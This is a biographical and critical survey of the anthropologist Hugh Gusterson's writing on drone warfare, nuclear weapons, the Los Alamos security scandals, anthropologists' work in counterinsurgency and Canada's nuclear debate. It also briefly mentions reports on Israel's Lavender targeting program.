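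Three organizations kept their own counts for Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in London, gave the most weight to local reporters and witnesses. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank more favorable to drones, trusted official assessments more. The *Long War Journal*, which has strong ties to the US military, assumed that the dead were militants unless there was clear proof otherwise. Gusterson gives their totals as they stood when he wrote:

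| Organization | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2,438–3,942 | 416–959 |
| New America Foundation | 2,227–3,612 | 258–307 |
| *Long War Journal* | 2,903 | 156 |

Logos' review, *Hugh Gusterson, Drone*, says that he finds the highest estimates of deaths the most credible. In the book, though, a group of human rights lawyers from Stanford and New York University leans toward those estimates. Gusterson himself concludes only that American leaders had considerably understated the deaths, which even the lowest count supports.

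He also thinks the dispute is misleading, because both sides assume that civilians and combatants are separate groups. A young man might plant bombs for a month because he needs money or because his clan leader orders it. A villager might shelter Taliban fighters because he is afraid to refuse. This makes it hard to count the dead in Pakistan, but the convoy was a simpler case, since in the end nobody argued that its passengers were fighters.

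### What Gusterson would allow

Gusterson does not want a total ban on drones. He told Zackary that if he were on the ground, he would sometimes rather have a drone overhead than an F-16. He told Ash he had "no problem at all" with using them in legitimate war zones such as Iraq or Afghanistan, where they might be more discriminate than other weapons. But he considers double-tap strikes a war crime and compares them to attacking the Red Cross on a battlefield.

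He also holds that US strikes outside official war zones are illegal. If American agents set off a car bomb in Yemen, he told Ash, everyone would call it terrorism, and he thinks a drone missile is basically the same thing. The Obama administration relied on a 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and on the right to act against imminent threats. Gusterson finds neither argument convincing. He cites Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. Fifteen months passed between the legal memo authorizing his killing and the strike, which makes it hard to believe the threat was imminent.

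Gusterson's position is weakest on consent. He told Ash that a country "cannot kill people in countries with which you are not at war". But by his own account in *Drone*, international law lets a state use force on another's territory if the other government agrees, and he thinks Pakistan's leaders secretly did. Pakistan's parliament voted in 2012 to demand an end to the strikes, so it is unclear whose consent should count. The rule he gave Ash is easier to apply than the law he describes because it does not depend on consent, but it also forbids strikes that the law would allow.

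His larger worry is about democracy. Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who have to bear the costs of a war will be slow to start one. Gusterson accepts this with some caution, because voters sometimes want a war, as the British did over the Falklands in 1982. He fears that drones remove much of that restraint because no Americans come home in body bags.

General David Deptula of the US Air Force, whom Gusterson calls the "high priest" of drones, sees the lack of American casualties as their main advantage. Deptula also calls the idea of confining force to a defined battle area an "anachronistic construct" because, he says, the enemy does not respect lines on a map. Gusterson agrees that the old categories of war fit drone warfare badly, but he wants firmer limits on where a president can kill people.

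Gusterson and Deptula debated on the radio for an hour. Gusterson told Zackary that he had asked Deptula to name a counterinsurgency war that could serve as a model for winning, and that Deptula could not. This was a good question, though Gusterson's list of failures included Malaya, which military historians commonly count as a British success.

His differences with the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou are smaller. Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone* anticipated so much of Gusterson's argument that he considered giving up his own book. Both men think killing people who cannot strike back looks more like hunting than war. But Gusterson told Ash that Chamayou exaggerates the drone's power, overlooks the ways insurgents evade it and fails to distinguish Afghanistan, where Americans were vulnerable, from places like Yemen, where they were not.

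The war in Ukraine has since been a hard test of two claims Gusterson made in this period. He told Zackary that drones would spread, noting that the Islamic State, Nigeria and Pakistan had already used their own. He also told Ash that drones could easily be shut down by countries with decent air forces, which would confine their use to the poorest parts of the world.

The war in Ukraine supported the first claim and strongly contradicted the second. Russia and Ukraine both had air defenses, and both used huge numbers of drones, many of them small and cheap enough to lose. Gusterson was thinking of slow, expensive aircraft like the Predator, for which his claim holds up better. But in his own history of the drone, he describes how Israel sent up drones in 1973 for Egypt to shoot at, in order to locate and bomb the Egyptian missile batteries.

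### Roboprocesses and Lavender

In *Life by Algorithms* (2019), Gusterson and Catherine Besteman turned to automated decisions in civilian life. They coined the word "roboprocess" for an automated or rule-bound procedure that produces absurd or harmful results and is hard for a person to override. In a review also titled *Life by Algorithms*, Schüler-Costa explains the idea with a British comedy sketch. A girl arrives at a hospital to have her tonsils out, but the computer lists her for a double hip replacement, and the clerk shrugs instead of asking someone to correct it.

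In the introduction, Gusterson traces roboprocesses to the bureaucracies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while Besteman stresses in the afterword what automation and measurement have added. The other contributors write about subjects including banking, schools, deportation, criminal justice and surveillance. In one chapter, Alex Blanchette describes industrial pig farms that pursue productivity targets in ways that harm the animals and the workers. The targets also leave out the workers' emotional labor in caring for the pigs, which the farms need to function.

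Schüler-Costa admires the cases but objects that the editors weaken the concept somewhat by applying it so broadly. The pig farm case supports this objection, because managers measuring the wrong things is a different problem from a computer making a decision that nobody can reverse.

A strike that Gusterson describes in *Drone* fits the definition better. American databases wrongly listed the phone of Zabet Amanullah, an Afghan politician, as that of a Taliban commander. Amanullah used his own name on the phone and was campaigning for election at the time, with his picture in the newspapers. Analysts decided that the name was the commander's alias, and the military killed Amanullah in an airstrike. People made every decision in this case, but they trusted the databases despite plain evidence of the error.

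Gusterson told Milkman in 2017 that a world of autonomous drones choosing whom to kill would be "a complete nightmare", and that "we seem to be on autopilot towards that world". In 2024 he published an editorial in *Anthropology Today*, "It's All Lavender in Gaza", about an Israeli targeting system. World Politics Review's *The Real 'Killer Robots' Are Already Here* (2024) describes a report that April by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel was using Lavender, an AI program, to draw up lists of people to kill. According to the article, the lists included suspected low-level Hamas militants at home with their families, and soldiers largely rubber-stamped the strikes.

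## Columns, edited books and campaigns against militarism

Gusterson has argued publicly about weapons for nearly as long as he has studied them. His main outlet was his column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which included more than sixty pieces, according to the Carter School. He was writing for the magazine by 2008. By 2020 he had a regular column in *Sapiens*, an online anthropology magazine, where he wrote about Donald Trump's threat to bomb Iranian cultural sites and then mostly about the pandemic.

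Gusterson's *Bulletin* pieces were most often about nuclear weapons, but he also wrote about nuclear power and the military's interest in social science. In March 2011, less than two weeks after the Fukushima accident began, Anthropology Now's *Nuclear Lessons* (2011) directed readers to his latest piece.

### Who weakened the weapons laboratories

In a longer article for the magazine, *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), Gusterson argued that Washington had hurt the weapons laboratories more than the anti-nuclear movement had. The laboratories' scientists had survived the protests of the 1980s and the end of the Cold War. By 2011, scientists at Los Alamos said morale was the worst in the laboratory's history, and they blamed politicians and administrators who were supposed to be on their side.

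Gusterson dates the decline to March 1999, when the *New York Times* reported that a Chinese-American scientist at Los Alamos had stolen weapons secrets for China. Energy secretary Bill Richardson leaked the scientist's name, Wen Ho Lee, to journalists. The government charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling national security information and held him in solitary confinement for 278 days, then dropped all but one count. The judge apologized to him from the bench. Lee had copied secret simulation codes, so Gusterson does not treat him as innocent. One designer compared the copying to "driving 80 miles per hour in a school zone". But Gusterson found no evidence that Lee gave the codes to anyone or that his colleagues did the same.

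In 2000 two computer disks of weapons data disappeared from a vault and turned up behind a copy machine. FBI agents gave scientists polygraph tests and took some from their beds at night for questioning in Albuquerque, two hours away. That summer Gusterson found one of the country's most senior warhead designers going through his own filing cabinets with a stamp, because a new rule required him to mark the second-to-last page of every report "secret" in case the last page fell off.

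Senators and newspapers blamed these lapses on a "culture of arrogance" at Los Alamos. Gusterson thought culture was the wrong explanation. Los Alamos required scientists, who worked on several mesas, to return their disks to a central vault, which almost guaranteed that some would go missing. Livermore avoided this problem because it had moved much of its secret data onto a secure network and did not insist on a single vault.

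This comparison is the best part of the article, since scientists at the two laboratories did much the same work. But Gusterson is too lenient toward Los Alamos when he compares the disks to overdue library books. Staff noticed in early May that the disks were gone and took more than three weeks to tell the Energy Department.

Gusterson's account of morale has independent support. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for President Clinton in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and found that the Lee case, a recent wildfire and the disk investigation had together devastated morale and productivity.

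In Gusterson's account, the second stage of the decline was the leadership of Admiral Pete Nanos. In July 2004 Nanos stopped all classified work after two storage devices seemed to be missing, though investigators later concluded that the devices had never existed. He shut down everything else two days after a laser apparently injured a student's eye. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian (2004) recalls Nanos telling the staff that powerful people in Congress thought academic culture was incompatible with running a high-security laboratory.

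In the last stage, a for-profit company took over management and, Gusterson writes, cared more about bonuses than about science. The company's later record gives him some support. In 2014 a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and in 2018 the government gave the contract to a nonprofit group. But a careless laboratory would also be likely to pack a drum badly, so the accident doesn't settle whether the managers or the culture were at fault.

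The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, drew different lessons from the same events. In *Disarmament Group Calls for Greater Openness, Accountability at New Mexico Nuclear Labs* (2004), it called the security lapses the "tip of iceberg" and argued that both design laboratories had needed more oversight for decades, but it doubted that tighter security would work.

Gusterson told Zackary that a *Bulletin* piece on this theme went viral and that three former directors of the weapons laboratories sent him thank-you messages. He did not give its title, but his description fits the Los Alamos article. The Albuquerque weekly Alibi called the article a thorough debunking, but noted that some people had suggested Gusterson was the scientists' "sock puppet". The label is unfair, since he had spent years criticizing their work, but he did rely heavily on what they told him.

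He also told Zackary that the culprits were "conservatives and Washington bureaucrats". Blaming conservatives fits the evidence poorly, because Richardson served in a Democratic administration and Richard Bryan of Nevada, one of the senators Gusterson quotes complaining about security, was a Democrat.

### Whose bombs are safe

In his 1999 essay "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", Gusterson argues that the weapons scientists' double standard about who can be trusted with the bomb is common among American politicians, journalists and experts, both liberal and conservative. The essay appeared soon after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but he had been working on the idea since his 1991 working paper *Orientalism and the Arms Race*.

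*A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), which Gusterson wrote for MIT, summarizes the argument. Kenneth Adelman, an official in the Reagan administration, said the real danger came from "some miserable Third World country". Hans Bethe, a physicist famous for his work on disarmament, wanted the bomb to stay with "more responsible countries" that could deter the others. Gusterson connects such remarks to what the literary scholar Edward Said called Orientalism, the habit of describing the West as rational and the East as its impulsive opposite.

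Gusterson examines four common arguments against letting more countries have nuclear weapons. One is that poor countries can't afford them. After India's first test in 1974, a Washington official said, "I don't see how this is going to grow more rice." Gusterson grants that such criticism is "not necessarily wrong", but thinks it applies to the West too. The United States spent 4% of its national product on the military in the 1990s, against India's 2.8%, and had 36 million people below the poverty line.

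Gusterson also disputes the argument that deterrence will be unstable between neighbors such as India and Pakistan because their missiles could reach the other country in minutes. Commentators contrasted this with the half hour that American and Soviet missiles supposedly needed, but he replies that this figure applied only to land-based intercontinental missiles. Submarines could fire from close to the other side's coast, and the United States had also based shorter-range Jupiter missiles in Europe. By the 1980s, accurate missiles with several warheads each had given both superpowers a reason to launch at the first warning of an attack.

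The other two arguments are that these countries lack the technical skill and the political maturity to handle nuclear weapons. Gusterson answers by pointing to America's nuclear accidents and the conduct of Western leaders.

The best objection to Gusterson's argument comes from Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist known for documenting American nuclear near-accidents. *South Asian nuclear safety in fallible hands* (Fernandez, 2011) reports a lecture in which Sagan reasoned that if countries with competent civilian control make mistakes, countries with weaker control and less professional armies will behave dangerously. He starts from the same American failures that Gusterson cites but reaches a different conclusion, without assuming anything about Eastern character. Sagan (2001) also set out to rebut the hopeful view that the bomb would keep the peace between India and Pakistan. In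 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan's army had sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir and started a war.

Neither country used its nuclear weapons in that war, and both established and new nuclear states have made mistakes since then. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads across the United States without knowing it. In 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan.

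Gusterson is right that Western commentators often excused at home what they condemned abroad. But the dangers of the Cold War don't make South Asia any safer. People can also oppose new arsenals without holding a double standard, because each one adds to the risk of war or accident.

His argument fits better with disarmament than with more bombs. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five official nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament in good faith, and he insists that they keep that promise. Other writers have used similar complaints to defend new arsenals. Sublation Magazine's *DEI Nuclearism* (2025) praises Gusterson for avoiding crude anti-Western analysis and criticizes what it calls "reverse" nuclear orientalism, in which leftists treat a poorer country's bomb as a form of liberation.

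### Three edited books

*Cultures of Insecurity* (1999) makes a more general version of the same argument. Its contributors, from anthropology and international relations, argue that officials and experts decide what counts as a threat to the state rather than simply discovering it, and that in doing so they also define who "we" are. Gusterson's chapter, "Missing the End of the Cold War in International Security", examines how a leading security journal wrote about the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. He found that its authors took the superpower rivalry for granted and hardly considered that it might end. This was a real failure, though few people in any field, including anthropology, predicted the Soviet collapse.

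In *Why America's Top Pundits Are Wrong* (2005), Gusterson, Catherine Besteman and their contributors criticize popular writers such as Samuel Huntington, Robert Kaplan and Thomas Friedman for presenting conflict between cultures as natural, and inequality or free-market globalization as inevitable. Gusterson wrote one of the book's two chapters on Huntington, who had predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would occur between civilizations. He attacks Huntington for treating civilizations as uniform and isolated, when people within any culture disagree with one another and constantly borrow from outside it.

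*The Insecure American* (2009) is about life in the United States. Gusterson and Besteman wrote the introduction, and their contributors discuss subjects such as gated communities, low-wage work, immigration and the country's habit of going to war. The book blames much of Americans' insecurity on policies that weakened unions and public services while military spending stayed high. It relies more on ethnography than the other two collections, but the contributors did that ethnography, not Gusterson.

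### Anthropologists and counterinsurgency

In 2007 the US Army began attaching small teams of civilian social scientists to combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq, under a program called the Human Terrain System. The teams interviewed local people and advised commanders on matters such as clan disputes and village leadership. The program's best-known defender was its senior social scientist, Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who had written her doctoral thesis on the British campaign in Northern Ireland.

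McFate argued that armies will fight with or without anthropologists, and that officers who misunderstand a society kill more of its people. She told the *New York Times* that she was "anthropologizing the military", not militarizing anthropology. The newspaper described a team in eastern Afghanistan that had noticed that many widows lived in one area. Their sons had to support them and were joining the insurgents for the pay, so the team proposed job training for the widows. The local American commander said his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60% since the team arrived.

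Gusterson and ten colleagues founded the Network of Concerned Anthropologists that year. About a thousand anthropologists signed the group's pledge to stay out of counterinsurgency work. Critics' main ethical objections to the program were that a villager can't freely refuse to answer someone who arrives with armed soldiers, and that an anthropologist who passes information to a brigade can't control whether officers use it to choose targets. The commander's 60% figure was also weak evidence, because he had no comparable area without a team and many other things affect the level of fighting.

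The American Anthropological Association's executive board largely agreed with the critics and expressed disapproval of the program in October 2007. A commission of the association reached a similar verdict two years later. By then three of the program's social scientists had died from attacks in the field. The program had cost more than $700 million when the Army closed it in 2014, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan. The Network helped win the argument within anthropology, but there is little sign that it shortened the program, which had hired few trained anthropologists anyway.

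In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced Minerva, a Pentagon program that paid university researchers to study subjects such as religion, terrorism and the Chinese military. Gates promised that the work would be open and that critics of the government would be welcome. In a *Bulletin* column that June, "The U.S. Military's Quest to Weaponize Culture", Gusterson warned that the Pentagon saw anthropology as the physics of the war on terror. He argued that funding can distort scholarship even without censorship, since researchers who hope for another grant may choose their questions to suit the funder. He added that the public comes to think of such subjects as the military's business. He wanted civilian agencies to pay for the research instead.

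Gates partly met this objection by having the National Science Foundation help select some of the projects. The comparison with physics turned out to be exaggerated, since Minerva's initial budget was about $50 million over five years and anthropology never came to depend on it. Gusterson's point about self-censorship is harder to judge, because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to propose. The Pentagon ended the program in 2025, when it scrapped its social science research to save money.

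The Network set out its case in *The Counter-Counterinsurgency Manual* (2009), whose title mocks the Army's 2006 counterinsurgency field manual, which McFate had helped write. In the Network's book, the anthropologist David Price shows that the field manual's section on culture copied passages from scholars without credit. Gusterson's chapter, "Militarizing Knowledge", is about how the Pentagon courts universities.

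The association's 2012 ethics code, which Gusterson helped write, was more moderate. It begins with the duty to do no harm. Under the code, anthropologists should be open about who pays for their work and why, and should avoid projects so secretive that they can't know the full purpose. But the code does not forbid work for the military, and the association does not punish members who break it.

Gusterson does not want a total ban either. He told Commons in 2022 that he would have advised the Army on caring for badly wounded soldiers if it had asked. He also said he would not condemn an anthropologist who was defending Ukraine against Russia. He said he would feel very differently about such work if another country invaded the United States.

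This answer makes his position more reasonable but shows that it combines two arguments. One is that the Human Terrain System was wrong because the wars were unjust, which gives people who supported the wars no reason to object to it. The other is that anthropologists could not protect the people they interviewed, an objection that should also apply to a Ukrainian anthropologist who reports on villagers to the army. Gusterson seems to hold both views, and he did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

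### Ukraine, first use and a Canadian bomb

Most of the Commons interview, published just over four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, was about nuclear war. Gusterson pointed out that no treaty required the United States to retaliate if Russia used a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which is not in NATO, and he said he would be "extremely surprised" if the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. He approved of President Biden's caution in keeping American and Russian forces apart. If Russia shot down an American pilot over Ukraine, he said, the public would want revenge and events would become hard to control.

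Gusterson described the Russian idea of "escalate to de-escalate", in which a cornered army uses a small nuclear weapon to shock its enemy into backing down. He thought this might work, but he also found retaliation quite plausible, especially if the weapon killed tens of thousands of soldiers instead of exploding over empty land.

He added that his earlier writing on nuclear winter was out of date, and that about a hundred weapons could now be expected to ruin harvests around the world. Scientists still disagree about this. A group at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a war on that scale between India and Pakistan would have much milder effects on the climate.

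Gusterson also told Commons about officials who had stood in the way of a nuclear launch:

- In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, worried about Richard Nixon's drinking and told the military to check any nuclear order with him.
- General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, took a similar precaution at the end of Trump's first term.
- During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasily Arkhipov overruled a Soviet submarine captain who wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at American ships.
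- In 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided that a Soviet warning of an American attack was a false alarm.

These stories show how much has depended on individuals, but some are less certain than he made them sound. The Schlesinger episode is known mainly from what Schlesinger said afterwards. Petrov's job was to report the warning, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, so it is uncertain whether he saved millions of lives.

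Gusterson called what Schlesinger did "completely illegal and unconstitutional" and "a very good thing". If both are true, the world has relied on officials to break the law at the right moment, which is a strong reason to change the law. He also contributed to a *Boston Review* forum on whether a president should be able to start a nuclear war alone. Another contributor, Senator Edward Markey, has proposed a bill to forbid a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war and authorized the strike. The bill would address a reckless first strike, but it would not prevent a launch prompted by a false alarm like Petrov's, in which leaders believe the other side has already attacked.

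Since moving to Canada, Gusterson has joined a debate over whether the country should acquire nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Wayne Eyre, a former head of the Canadian armed forces, said that Canada should not rule out doing so. Global News reported that the defence minister rejected the idea. Gusterson and Allison Macfarlane replied to Eyre in the *Globe and Mail* on February 13.

According to the summary in *Nuclear Ambitions, Nuclear Consequences*, from the UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs, their article says that for a nuclear arsenal Canada would have to build plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, secure weapons factories, a remote underground test site and missiles able to reach Russia, China and the United States. One enrichment plant in New Mexico cost $5 billion, and cleaning up a former plutonium factory in Colorado cost more than $7 billion. Canada would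 also have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might encourage Japan, South Korea and Germany to follow.

The article is consistent with the 1999 essay in that Gusterson does not assume a bomb would be safe because Canadians owned it. But he and Macfarlane ask whether Canadians want to be "more like North Korea than, say, Australia and New Zealand". That question appeals to the division between respectable and disreputable countries that he had once criticized.
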